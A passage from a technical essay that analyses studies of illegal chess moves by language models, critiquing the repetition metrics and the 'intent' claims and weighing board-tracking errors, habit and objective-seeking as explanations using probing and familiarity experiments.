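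The longer games may explain some of the higher IMR, since ChatGPT's error rate rose as games went on. White's average advantage at move 20 was 285 under this prompt, slightly more than the baseline's 253. This contradicts Kuo and colleagues' description of ChatGPT's positions as considerably better.

The MRS rose to 0.64, the highest in the study. Kuo and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT chose moves more consistently because it tracked the board more accurately. If they are right, the rise counts against the view that repeated illegal moves mostly come from errors about where the pieces are, because on that view, repetition should have fallen as tracking improved. But a model can track the pieces better on average and still make the same mistake consistently in particular positions, and Kuo and colleagues did not separately test how accurately ChatGPT tracked the pieces.

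### Reasoning in words

In three versions, ChatGPT had to explain its moves. Because its replies contained sentences as well as a move, a second copy of the same model, with eight worked examples in its prompt, extracted the move and wrote it in SAN. In Rsn-Simple, the replies were one or two sentences long. In Rsn-DropCoT, ChatGPT typically assessed White's last move, listed several candidate moves with their consequences, and then chose one.

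All three versions had a higher IMR (0.34 to 0.40) and a higher MRS than the baseline. Game length explains little of this, since the average stayed between 18.11 and 19.56 moves. Move quality fell sharply, with White's advantage at move 20 rising to between 412 and 525. Kuo and colleagues blame false statements in the analyses, such as threats that did not exist. Longer replies contained more false statements, and the versions with longer replies also had more illegal moves.

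On this account, ChatGPT wrote something untrue about the board and then chose a move that fit it. A false analysis could lead ChatGPT to the same illegal move on every retry, which would raise the MRS without any stronger objective. In Rsn-Simple, however, the study's manual review of fifty games showed that ChatGPT usually gave its move before the explanation. In those replies, the explanation could not have led to the move, but the previous turn's analysis was still in the conversation and might have influenced it.

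Keeping one old analysis instead of up to eight raised the IMR from 0.37 to 0.40 and lowered the RBLM from 5.82 to 5.31. The authors compare this with "one-shot contamination", in which a model given a single example in its prompt imitates it too closely. They suggest a variety of analyses helped even though most were wrong.

### Describing the board in English

The Dsc-Base version gave ChatGPT the most information about the position. For every piece, the message listed its square, the enemy pieces it could capture, the pieces that could capture it and the pieces defending it. It also gave castling rights and marked any pawn open to en passant capture. To save space, the program kept only the latest description in the conversation.

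ChatGPT did worse with this prompt than with any other. Its first attempt was illegal on 47% of moves, and White's average advantage at move 20 was 763 centipawns, more than seven pawns. The replies were mostly bare moves in SAN, without the false analysis that the authors blamed in the reasoning versions. The authors suggest that ChatGPT had learned chess mainly from games in SAN and could not apply what it had learned to a description in English.

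The description could also have encouraged illegal captures, as the objective-driven explanation would predict, because it went through the possible captures piece by piece. But the paper does not report how many of the illegal moves were captures under any prompt, so its results cannot confirm the prediction.

### Listing earlier illegal attempts

In the Move-IlgRem version, ChatGPT received a reminder after an illegal attempt, repeating White's move and listing the illegal moves it had already tried on that turn. ChatGPT mostly avoided the listed moves, but its replacements were usually illegal too. The RBLM rose to 9.33, close to the limit of ten, and games averaged only 12.96 moves. The IMR was the lowest in the study, at 0.23, so ChatGPT began fewer runs of illegal attempts but rarely ended one with a legal move.

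The MRS fell to 0.06. A steep fall is unsurprising, because the prompt told ChatGPT which moves not to repeat, but 0.06 is impossible under the paper's definition. With at most ten attempts on a move, the formula gives at least 0.10, even if all ten differ. The program may have counted unreadable replies among the attempts but not among the distinct moves, or the figure may be an error.

Kuo and colleagues see "an exorbitant amount of randomness" in these attempts. They suspect that ChatGPT lost track of the board because it could not distinguish the moves in the reminders from the moves in the game. When the list appeared only after the latest move, and the program did not keep older lists in the conversation, the results resembled the baseline. This supports their explanation because it suggests that the old reminders made the results worse. Kuo and colleagues give no figures for these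 runs.

Scattered attempts can still share a target, so the low MRS does not show that ChatGPT lacked an aim.

### The correlation and the authors' conclusions

The RBLM fell under all five prompts that raised the MRS above the baseline. Kuo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.86 between the two, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. They do not say whether they compared individual games or averages. The correlation across the nine pairs of averages in the table is about −0.95, or −0.90 without the reminder version, so they probably used individual games. They call the reminder version an exception because its design prevents repetition, but it has the highest RBLM and the lowest MRS, which fits the correlation.

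They interpret a low RBLM as a sign that ChatGPT was considering fewer moves and was therefore more confident, meaning that its probability was concentrated on those moves. They interpret a high MRS the same way. They conclude that more natural language in the conversation, or a clearer representation of the board, strengthens the model's "intent". However, they did not measure these probabilities, and part of the correlation comes from arithmetic, because short runs of attempts tend to score higher on the MRS.

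The study gives special attention to Move-Repeat. When ChatGPT has been explaining its moves, it might repeat one merely to stay consistent with its explanations. The Move-Repeat prompt contained only the game record, yet it produced the highest MRS. Earlier explanations therefore can't be the only cause of repetition, but the result doesn't show whether ChatGPT was pursuing an objective or returning to a familiar move.

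They also conclude that a model that can recite the rules of chess but not reliably apply them may be unsafe for work that depends on applying many rules accurately, such as medical diagnosis or legal interpretation. The chess results are a reason to test for this problem in those fields, but they do not measure how common it is there.

In the study, "intent" means only non-random choice, and the search for a consistent strategy across several moves is left to future work. IMR, RBLM and MRS could not detect such a strategy because they treat each position separately. A model that pursued the same queen for ten turns could have the same scores as one that fixed on an unrelated move each turn.

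## What repeated illegal moves can and cannot show

Kuo and colleagues base their argument for "intent" on two measures: how many illegal attempts ChatGPT made in a row (the RBLM) and how often those attempts were the same move (the MRS). They published only averages, but these are enough to check what each measure can show. The calculations below use those averages and are not in their paper.

### Illegal attempts cluster in certain positions

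At baseline, ChatGPT's first attempt was illegal on 26% of moves, but its retries failed far more often. If each retry has a probability q of being illegal and the program stops after ten attempts, a run of illegal attempts has an average length of

(1 − q¹⁰) / (1 − q)

Setting this equal to the reported average of 6.78 gives the earlier estimate of about 0.91.

The two rates are compatible if positions differ in difficulty. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which analyses repeated attempts at problems in general, gives each problem its own probability of success per attempt. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the mix of easy and hard problems with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In a Beta distribution that reproduces ChatGPT's two baseline averages, an attempt has less than a 10% chance of being illegal in about 63% of positions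 and more than a 90% chance in about 16%. Other curves would fit the two averages equally well, but any of them must include some positions where ChatGPT nearly always fails.

The 0.91 may be somewhat too high. Kuo and colleagues define the RBLM for each game, so the reported figure is probably an average of game averages. Nearly every game ended on a run of ten, and in a game with only one difficult move, that run alone determines the game's average. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 0.86, still more than three times the rate for first attempts.

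Clustering therefore rules out bad luck in sampling as the cause of the long runs, though luck may explain some single illegal attempts.

Even a model without any direction would fail in clusters. Suppose it always picks at random from twenty plausible-looking moves, each equally likely. In an ordinary position, fifteen of them might be legal, so a quarter of its attempts would fail. When its king is in check, perhaps only two are legal, so nine in ten attempts would fail. Those rates are close to ChatGPT's.

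### A long run does not show uncertainty

Kuo and colleagues read a high RBLM as uncertainty and a low one as confidence. But when each retry is a fresh draw, the length of a run depends only on the total probability of the illegal moves, not on how it is divided among them. A model will average 6.78 illegal attempts whether it puts 91% on a single illegal capture or spreads 91% evenly over thirty illegal moves. A model that is certain of one illegal move will make ten attempts every time, so the most confident model possible gets the highest RBLM.

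Some experiments with other board games come close to this extreme. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) had two small language models play Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. The models always chose the most probable token. In one version, the program removed each failed move from the conversation and asked again from the same position. Of the moves that failed, 94% exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the failed move is removed, always choosing the most probable token makes repetition nearly inevitable, whether or not the model has an aim.

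The share of repeats also depended heavily on how the program handled a failed move. When the program left the move and the error message in the conversation, the share was 72%, and 81% of all moves were rejected. When it blocked every move that had already failed, exact repeats almost disappeared, but 79% of moves were still illegal. The models did not gain or lose an objective between these two versions of the program.

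The calculations for ChatGPT therefore apply only to experiments that redraw a move from unchanged text. Kaggle instead sends a retry message saying that the move was invalid, but not why (*Game Arena*, 2026). A model that repeats the move there has done so despite a warning.

### The repetition score rises as runs get shorter

The MRS does measure whether attempts match, but it also depends on how many attempts there were.

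To separate the two influences, let S be the true concentration of illegal moves in a position, meaning the probability that two fresh illegal attempts would be the same move. Let a be the number of illegal attempts. Because the two draws behind the MRS are with replacement, they pick the same attempt twice with probability 1/a, which is an automatic match. Otherwise, the two attempts match with probability S. The expected score is therefore

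S + (1 − S)/a

If S is 0.3, the expected scores are:

| Illegal attempts | Expected MRS |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.37 |

The model's preferences are identical in all four rows, and only the length of the run changes.

Statisticians have known about this problem for a long time. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, who introduced the index that the MRS reproduces, also gave a version for samples that is correct on average:

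Σ c(c − 1) / (a(a − 1))

Here c is the number of times each distinct illegal move occurs. The formula counts matches only between separate attempts. If one move occurs four times and another once, it gives 0.60 instead of 0.68, and for five different moves it gives 0 instead of 0.20. Turns with only one illegal attempt are excluded because they have no pair to compare.

Tiffeau-Mayer (2023), in *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index*, warns that calculating the index directly from sample shares, as the MRS does, causes severe bias in small samples. Runs of at most ten attempts are very small samples. The corrected index is noisy for short runs (a run of two can score only 0 or 1), so researchers would have to average it over many positions. Tiffeau-Mayer also derives an unbiased estimate of the corrected index's sampling variance, which works for runs of four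 or more attempts and could provide the margins of error that the ChatGPT study lacks.

### How much of the increase is real

Kuo and colleagues' data would give the corrected score directly, but the published averages allow only an estimate. If we assume for simplicity that all difficult positions under a given prompt have the same retry rate and the same S, the baseline averages imply an S of about 0.34. For each prompt, the table shows what the MRS would have been if only run length had changed and S had stayed at 0.34, followed by the S that the reported score implies.

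| Version | Reported MRS | Expected MRS with S at 0.34 | Implied S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Int-Illegal | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Int-Rules | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Move-Repeat | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Rsn-Simple | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Rsn-CoT | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Rsn-DropCoT | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Dsc-Base | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Shorter runs account for about half of the rise from 0.51 at baseline to 0.63 in Rsn-DropCoT, where ChatGPT reasoned step by step and kept only its latest analysis. They account for about four-fifths of the rise in Dsc-Base, which described the board in English, but less than a third in Move-Repeat, which supplied the full game record.

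These proportions depend on how much the runs varied in length, which the study does not report. If all runs under a prompt were about equally long, their length would explain only a fifth of the rise in Rsn-DropCoT. If instead every run lasted either one attempt or ten, with ChatGPT recovering immediately or not at all, run length would explain the whole rise.

The increases in Move-Repeat and Rsn-Simple remain at both extremes if the baseline had the same kind of pattern. In the one-or-ten case, for example, the implied S rises from 0.15 at baseline to 0.25 in Move-Repeat. The increase for the English description disappears and even reverses. So Kuo and colleagues have reasonable evidence that the full game record made ChatGPT's illegal moves more concentrated, but not that natural language generally did.

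### A score that cannot be right

The MRS of 0.06 reported for Move-IlgRem is below the lowest possible score, which is about 0.11 for an average run of 9.33 attempts.

If the only cause is that the program counted unreadable replies as attempts but not as distinct moves, more than four in ten replies must have been unreadable.

That way of counting would distort the other scores too. When a share u of the attempts is unreadable, the score shrinks by a factor of about (1 − u)². With only 10% unreadable replies, a true score of 0.63 would become 0.51, which match the reported scores for Rsn-DropCoT (0.63) and the baseline (0.51). The reasoning versions used a second copy of the model to extract moves, which could have reduced the number of unreadable replies. There is no evidence that this caused the difference between the two scores, but until someone explains the 0.06, the other scores are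 also less certain than they look.

### The correlation between the two measures

Kuo and colleagues do not state the unit of their −0.86 correlation between RBLM and MRS, and the published averages give about −0.95 instead.

The unit of analysis matters because correlations between averages can differ greatly from correlations between individual cases. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of an epidemiological study, gives an invented example in which two variables correlate at 0.998 across group averages but at −0.07 across individuals.

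We should expect a strong negative correlation here even if concentration never changes, because the number of attempts is the main component of the RBLM and is also in the denominator of the MRS. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* describes the same problem in biology, where researchers plot a rate of change against the time over which they measured it. Time is already the rate's denominator, which biases the relationship downwards.

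In the table above, the expected scores with S fixed at 0.34 fall almost exactly on a straight line against the RBLM, so their correlation is close to −1. A correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow a line, regardless of the line's steepness. The wider range of the reported scores, 0.44 to 0.64 compared with 0.48 to 0.58 for the expected scores, is what suggests a real change in concentration.

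If the correlation of −0.86 was calculated from individual games, more of it could reflect real differences, because chance variation in which moves come up would weaken the purely arithmetical relationship. Kuo and colleagues could check this by recalculating it with Simpson's corrected score.

The correlation stays strong without the reminder version. That version is far from the other eight, and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns that a single outlying point can inflate a correlation.

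### Repetition without a purpose

Even a perfect measure of concentration would not show why the model favoured a move. Language models also repeat mistakes in tasks where there is no piece to capture. For *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer, they drew fifteen more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error "self-consistent" if all sixteen answers meant the same thing, which corresponds to a repetition score of 1.

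Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models got larger, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors also differed between models. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues suggest that the errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases acquired in later training, but they did not test either cause. Their results don't establish what happened in ChatGPT's chess games, but they do show that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer without any obvious reward for doing so.

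Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish arbitrary errors from consistent ones in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They call a wrong answer arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. They say consistent errors can come from false training data, lying in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning. Of these causes, only lying in pursuit of a reward resembles the objective-driven explanation of illegal moves.

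MacDermott and colleagues define a measure of goal-directedness that distinguishes repetition from purpose more formally. A mouse that always turns left scores zero for seeking the cheese if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal its decisions cannot affect.

Repetition can still count as evidence, but only against explanations that make it unlikely. Suppose someone initially gives a 25% probability to each of four explanations: evenly spread arbitrary moves, an objective, a board error and a habit. Suppose also that marked repetition has a 10% chance of occurring if the moves are arbitrary and a 60% chance under each of the other explanations. After seeing marked repetition, that person should lower the probability of arbitrary moves to about 5% and raise each of the others to about 32%. An objective is then more probable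 than before, but no more probable than a board error or a habit.

### What is left of each explanation

The scores rule out only part of the arbitrary-move explanation. A model choosing evenly among about three illegal moves would produce an S of 0.34 (1/0.34 ≈ 2.9). In the one-or-ten case, where S is 0.15, the equivalent number is between six and seven. Neither score fits an even spread over twenty moves in every position. But an average of 0.34 could also result if ChatGPT repeated one move in 30% of difficult positions and chose evenly among twenty in the rest. Most of its failures would then be arbitrary, even though the average seems to exclude this. Publishing the distribution of scores, instead of the mean, would settle the question.

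Knowing which moves ChatGPT repeated would help to assess the objective-driven explanation, but neither measure records this. The MRS can even be misleadingly low when ChatGPT has a real objective, as in the earlier example of attempts to take one queen with several pieces. If four of ten attempts use a knight, three use a bishop and three use a pawn, the MRS is only 0.34.

Farquhar and colleagues solved a similar problem with written answers by grouping those with the same meaning before measuring how much they varied. All ten attempts in this run would capture the queen, so grouping the moves by the piece they would capture gives a score of 1. That score wouldn't prove that the model had an objective, because it could also have repeated the capture because it was familiar or because it had the board position wrong.

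The board-error and habit explanations both fit the clustering and the repetition. Habit may also fit the rise in Move-Repeat, since a full game record looks more like the published games that ChatGPT probably learned chess from. Kuo and colleagues did not check how common the repeated moves were in ordinary games.

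## Moves that fit a mistaken picture of the board

A player who misremembers where one piece stands can follow every rule of chess and still propose an illegal move. According to the board-error explanation, a language model's illegal moves come from the same kind of mistake. For example, a model might propose f3e5 because it tracks the board incorrectly and places a knight on f3.

This explanation is too easy to apply, because almost any illegal move would be legal on some imaginary board. *LLM Chess* includes a sample error message that rejects the move b6c5 for Black, in a position with a white knight on b6. The move would be legal if b6 held a black bishop or queen, or if a black pawn on b6 could capture on c5. Supporting the explanation therefore requires separate evidence about the model's picture of the board.

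### Errors by a model trained only on chess

For *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained small models with GPT-2's architecture only on game records. Each move was written as two tokens, the starting square and the ending square. The researchers tested each model by giving it the first 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game, counting each player's turn as one move. They then added the starting square of a piece that could legally move and took the model's most probable next token as the ending square.

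Suppose the game began e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 and the researchers add f1, where White has a bishop. Bishops don't move sideways, so if the model answers g1, it may have lost track of what stands on f1. If it answers g2, it has probably missed White's own pawn there.

Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the illegal answers into four classes:

- **Unreachable square.** No kind of piece could make the move, as with f1 to e4. The model has failed at the geometry of chess moves, whatever its picture of the board.
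- **Wrong piece.** Some other kind of piece could make the move, but the one on the starting square could not. The model has lost track of which piece stands there.
- **Blocked path.** Another piece stands in the way or, if it belongs to the same side, on the ending square. The model has lost track of that piece or has not learned that it matters.
- **King left in check.** The piece can move that way, but its own king is under attack afterwards. The model may have misplaced the king or the attacker, or it may have both right and fail to connect them.

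Each model chose an unreachable square fewer than five times. The table shows the other errors in 1,000 test positions, where the researchers gave the model the starting square of the piece that the player actually moved.

| Training games | Wrong piece | Blocked path | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With enough games, the model almost never lost track of the piece it was moving. Nearly all its remaining errors involved other pieces.

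The researchers also trained a version on games in which the letter of the moving piece sometimes appeared before a move. They could then give this version an N and see where it placed a knight. After 200,000 games, it gave a correct square every time for the kind of piece the player moved next, and 99.6% of the time for another kind. Locating its own pieces was not enough to keep its moves legal, since it still made 19 blocked-path errors in the ending-square test and left the king in check 11 times. The questions did not cover pawns or the opponent's pieces, so the model may have misplaced the pieces that blocked the path or gave the check.

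The test also leaves out one kind of board error, moving a piece from an empty square (as in f3e5), because the researchers always supplied an occupied starting square.

### Fewer errors on moves people would play

The researchers tested each position twice, once with the piece the player actually moved and once with another piece that could legally move, picked at random. The moves leading up to the position were the same both times. These are the results for the model trained on 200,000 games, leaving out positions where it made an error of a different class:

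| Error | Piece actually moved | Another piece |
|---|---|---|
| King left in check | 12 of 989 (1.2%) | 49 of 968 (5.1%) |
| Blocked path | 10 of 987 (1.0%) | 26 of 945 (2.8%) |

Wrong-piece errors stayed rare in both tests, at one and four.

Part of the gap could come from which pieces were moved. The king was the moving piece in 13% of the first set and about a third of the second, and king moves are risky because many squares near a king can be under attack. Based on the paper's breakdown of errors, if the model had kept its error rates from the first set on the second set's mix of positions, it would have left the king in check about 21 times, not 49. The mix therefore explains only about a quarter of the increase in these errors. It explains none of the increase in blocked paths, most of which comes from rooks (3 errors in 355 moves, then 17 in 267). These estimates are rough because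 the counts are small.

Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may have imitated its training games without learning a general method for avoiding blocked paths and checks. Moves in real games are legal, so a model that names a typical move will usually name a legal one, even without verifying it. Imitation helped less when the researchers made the model move a piece that no player would have moved.

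This counts against the simplest version of the board-error explanation, in which the model works out one complete picture of the board and chooses every move from it. If the model had used the same picture in both tests, similar moves should have failed about equally often. But a model might work out only the lines that matter for the moves it is likely to make, which would leave its picture least accurate where people seldom move.

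A single error can fit almost any explanation. In one position, Black's king was in check and the queen's only legal move was to block on c7, where White could take it. The model moved the queen to c6 instead. It may have misread the check, or it may have favoured a square where the queen looked safer. The paper includes joking captions about such motives, one of which describes a bishop that "forgets reality in pursuit of fantasy queen kill".

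### Reading and editing the board inside a model

Researchers can also look for the picture inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from these numbers. For chess, researchers train one probe per square, with 13 possible answers: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. If A is the list of activations and W the table of weights that the probe learns, its probabilities for the 13 answers are

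P = softmax(A · W)

where softmax is the same conversion of scores into probabilities that a language model uses for tokens.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models on the plain PGN text of 16 million Lichess games. The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. The best linear probes on its activations identified 99.6% of squares correctly in games that weren't used to train the model or the probes. Probes on an untrained copy reached 74.7%, because many squares are usually empty. A linear probe is too simple to replay a game, so the board can't have come from the probe alone.

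An accuracy of 99.6% still means about one wrong square in every four boards. Only about one in 500 of the model's moves was illegal, so most of these errors were either harmless or errors in the probe rather than the model.

A probe shows that the activations contain a board, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Karvonen edited the board in the activations and left the text of the game unchanged. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the direction representing "my pawn on c2" from the activations. He then sampled five moves and checked whether each was legal on the real board and on the board without that piece.

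| Larger model | Legal on the real board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| After the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% is weaker evidence than the fall in moves that were legal on the real board. Before the edit, the model mostly moved the deleted piece, so it could reach a high score afterward merely by moving something else. After the edit, 14.6% of moves were illegal on the real board. Only 8.0% were illegal on the edited board, so at least 6.6% of all moves were legal there but illegal on the real one. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving from d3 to c2, where the pawn still stood. At least 45% of the illegal moves after the edit therefore fit the false picture of the board that he had put into the model.

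The method comes from research on Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs on an 8 × 8 board. As Karvonen recounts, Li and colleagues trained a model on random legal games, used a probe to recover the board from the model's activations, and edited the board represented there. The model then played moves that were legal on the new board. Nanda and colleagues later got the same result with simpler, linear probes. Both groups succeeded only with models trained on random games, and the techniques worked poorly on a model trained on about 130,000 games between people. Karvonen suspected that this was too few games, which is consistent with his success using a far larger set of human chess games.

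These experiments show that a wrong internal board can cause illegal moves, but not how often this happens in an unedited model. The edits were also imprecise, because deleting one pawn made the model's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

### Whether chat models know where the pieces are

Karvonen's models learned only chess, whereas chat models learned from all kinds of text. Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of the leading chat models, but researchers can ask these models about the board.

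Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, tested 15 chat models on 3,500 questions. The easiest category covers the rules and the board. In one task, the model is given a position as a FEN string and must name the square of every piece. In others, it must list all the legal moves or give the FEN string that results after up to 15 further moves. Only exact matches count as correct. GPT-5 with reasoning got 97% of this category right, so by 2025 the best chat model could usually work out a position when that was the whole task.

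It did so less reliably when the board was only a step towards another answer. Wen and colleagues list misreading the board as one of four common causes of GPT-5's errors. In the position below, they asked for every skewer, an attack on a piece with a less valuable piece behind it on the same line.

```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . . . . . q p .
6  p . . b p . N p
5  . p . b . . . P
4  . . . . . P . .
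3  P . . . p . P .
2  . P . . . . . K
1  . . Q . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black's queen on f7 attacks the knight on g6, with a pawn behind the knight on h5. GPT-5 wrote that the knight was on f6 and answered that the queen attacked it down the f-file, with the pawn on f4 behind it. That would have been a skewer if the knight had been on f6. GPT-5 misplaced the knight by one square and then reasoned correctly from there, which is how illegal moves arise according to the board-error explanation.

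To test how much misreading the board mattered, Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces and their squares to every question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. The list gave away the answers to the piece-listing task, but that task makes up less than 3% of the questions, so most of the gain must have come from other tasks. Those tasks include judging positions and choosing comments as well as finding legal moves. Both models were weak, so the result is limited evidence about the strongest models.

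In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats illegal chess moves as a sign that language models cannot build and maintain an adequate model of the world. This is too strong as a general claim about chess, given Karvonen's probes and GPT-5's 97%. It also assumes that the model had the board wrong, although Kimi K2 sometimes had every piece on the right square when it failed at Kaggle.

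The board a model describes when asked may not be the one it uses to choose moves. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they rephrased a question, even in different languages. But when they used substantially different prompts that depended on the same information, the answers often disagreed. "List the pieces" and "choose a move" are prompts of this second kind.

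### Testing the move against the model's own board

The decisive check is to recover the model's picture of the board without using the illegal move, then see whether the move is legal on that board. If it usually is, the model is following the rules but applying them to the wrong position. If the recovered board is correct and the move is still illegal, a board error cannot be the cause.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ran a version of this check on 24 chess-only models, each with 86 million parameters. A program played White against each model and chose legal moves meant to provoke an illegal reply. In one version, the program picked whichever move made the probe's reading of the board most wrong. This should work well if board errors cause illegal moves, but it was often weaker than picking White's moves at random. Against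 the ordinary model trained on 16 million Lichess games, it succeeded in about 6% of games and random moves in about 11%. (These figures also count replies that wrongly declared the game over.)

The researchers then checked the illegal moves against the board that the probe had read. For the six models trained only to predict the next token, between 14% and 39% of the illegal moves were legal on that board. The paper at one point calls these figures the share that were illegal there, but its conclusion makes sense only if they are the share that were legal. On this evidence, board errors explain a minority of the illegal moves.

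Even that minority may be an overestimate, because a badly wrong board permits many moves that the real one forbids, so some illegal moves will fit it by chance. The share was largest, at 39%, for the model with the least accurate probe, which got 60% of pieces right, and was 19% for the model whose probe got 92% right. The maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues had the same problem. A fair test needs a control, such as checking each illegal move against equally wrong boards that the probe did not read from the model in that position.

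The figures may also be too low. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer and conclude that in most of their models it plays no causal role in the choice of move. Karvonen's results suggest that an earlier layer would be a better place to look. When he edited only the fifth layer of his eight-layer model, 85.5% of its moves were legal on the edited board. Editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, little more than the 41.0% with no edit. The model had apparently finished using the board by the last layer, so a probe there could read an accurate board even if a mistake in an earlier layer had already determined the move. Repeating the check on the middle layers would show whether more of the illegal moves fit a mistaken board.

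A stronger version of this check would also correct the board error. The experimenter would find positions where the model makes an illegal move and the probe shows a misplaced piece, correct that piece's location in the activations, and ask for the move again. If the board error caused the illegal move, the model should stop making it after this correction but not after an edit to an irrelevant square. If a chat model's activations are inaccessible, the experimenter could instead look for a false statement about the board in its written reasoning, correct it, and let the model continue from there.

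### Whether better board information should have helped

Kuo and colleagues doubted that misreading the board was ChatGPT's main problem, because it made illegal moves more often when given a full description of the board in English. This reasoning assumes that ChatGPT could use the description, which they also doubted. A plain list of pieces did help the models in *ChessQA*, but those models were newer and the tasks were different.

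The small chess models give the objection some support. When Toshniwal and colleagues added piece letters to the smallest training set, wrong-piece errors fell from 168 to 20, but blocked-path errors rose from 48 to 58 and moves that left the king in check only fell from 40 to 38. Better tracking of the moving piece did not help with errors that depend on several pieces at once, so a chat model could likewise know the squares better and still make those errors.

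In *ChessArena* (2025), a set of chess contests between language models, giving models a list of legal moves sharply reduced illegal moves. Every explanation predicts some improvement from such a list, so this result does not settle the question either.

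## Do illegal moves aim at valuable pieces, or follow habit?

Kuo and colleagues suggested that chat models break the rules in pursuit of valuable pieces. If so, many of their illegal moves should be captures, and the targeted pieces should be valuable. Researchers can check this without looking inside a model.

If illegal moves follow habit, many of them should also be captures, because captures are common in game records and at least one chat model was trained on many such records. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper saying that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, all between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly strong club level. A count of captures therefore means little without a baseline and some idea of how much illegal moves depend on familiarity.

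### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

The best evidence on familiarity comes from Pleiss and colleagues, who gave the models three sets of 500 positions as FEN strings. One set contains familiar positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of master games. Another contains positions that were reached by random moves and do not occur in the database. In the third, the pieces are scattered on the board, with up to ten per side besides the kings. The table shows how often the models' moves were illegal.

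| Model | Familiar | Random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows use the move each model wrote in UCI, while the Gemini and Claude rows use the move in SAN. Gemini and Claude ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

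From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the share of illegal moves fell by about four-fifths in familiar positions but hardly at all in scattered ones, as we would expect if the newer model had mainly become better at recalling common play. Reasoning made a much larger difference. At moderate effort, GPT-5 averaged about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a scattered one, and it made no illegal moves outside the scattered set. Pleiss and colleagues argue that someone who has really learned the rules should take longer in strange positions but follow the rules just as well. GPT-5 did take longer, but it still made illegal moves in about one in eight scattered positions.

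Claude's illegal-move rate of 72.0% is overstated because it counts unreadable replies as illegal. The researchers asked for a short answer and limited replies to 1,024 tokens, but in 200 of the 500 scattered positions Claude started reasoning in prose and reached the limit. They scored a cut-off reply as illegal unless it contained a legal move. Among the 300 complete replies, 54.3% were illegal, though that figure could be too low if Claude wrote at length in the positions it found hardest.

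Notation inflates some of the other figures. In the random-move set, about 29% of the moves that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning wrote in SAN were illegal, compared with 21% of those in UCI, although each reply was supposed to give the same move in both notations. The researchers' software also rejects ambiguous SAN moves, so part of the gap probably comes from notation errors rather than the choice of an illegal move.

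The pattern in the table could have causes other than habit. Scattered positions have odd pawn formations and fewer pieces, and their number of legal moves varies much more. Pleiss and colleagues also point out that a common FEN string may break into a few familiar tokens, while the string for a scattered position may break into fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. The model might then misread the board.

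In one of their familiar positions, from the Ruy López opening, the illegal move fits habit better than pursuit of an objective. GPT-3.5 proposed moving Black's queen to c8, where Black's own bishop stands. The move takes nothing and threatens nothing, so it is hard to say what objective it could serve. But queens often do go to c8 later in the game, once the bishop has left.

### Human habits without legal moves

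A much older model shows how much habitual moves and legal moves can differ. Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020), in *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, retrained the smallest GPT-2 on about 23,000 games, which they had rewritten as English sentences such as "White moves pawn from c2 to c4". They gave it prompts like "In move 20", collected about 156,000 moves, and compared them with moves from human games. They also trained versions on less of the text, down to one-sixteenth.

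| Piece | Share of human moves | Share of GPT-2's moves | Illegal, full text | Illegal, one-sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 26.2% | 32.9% | 0.03% | 0.26% |
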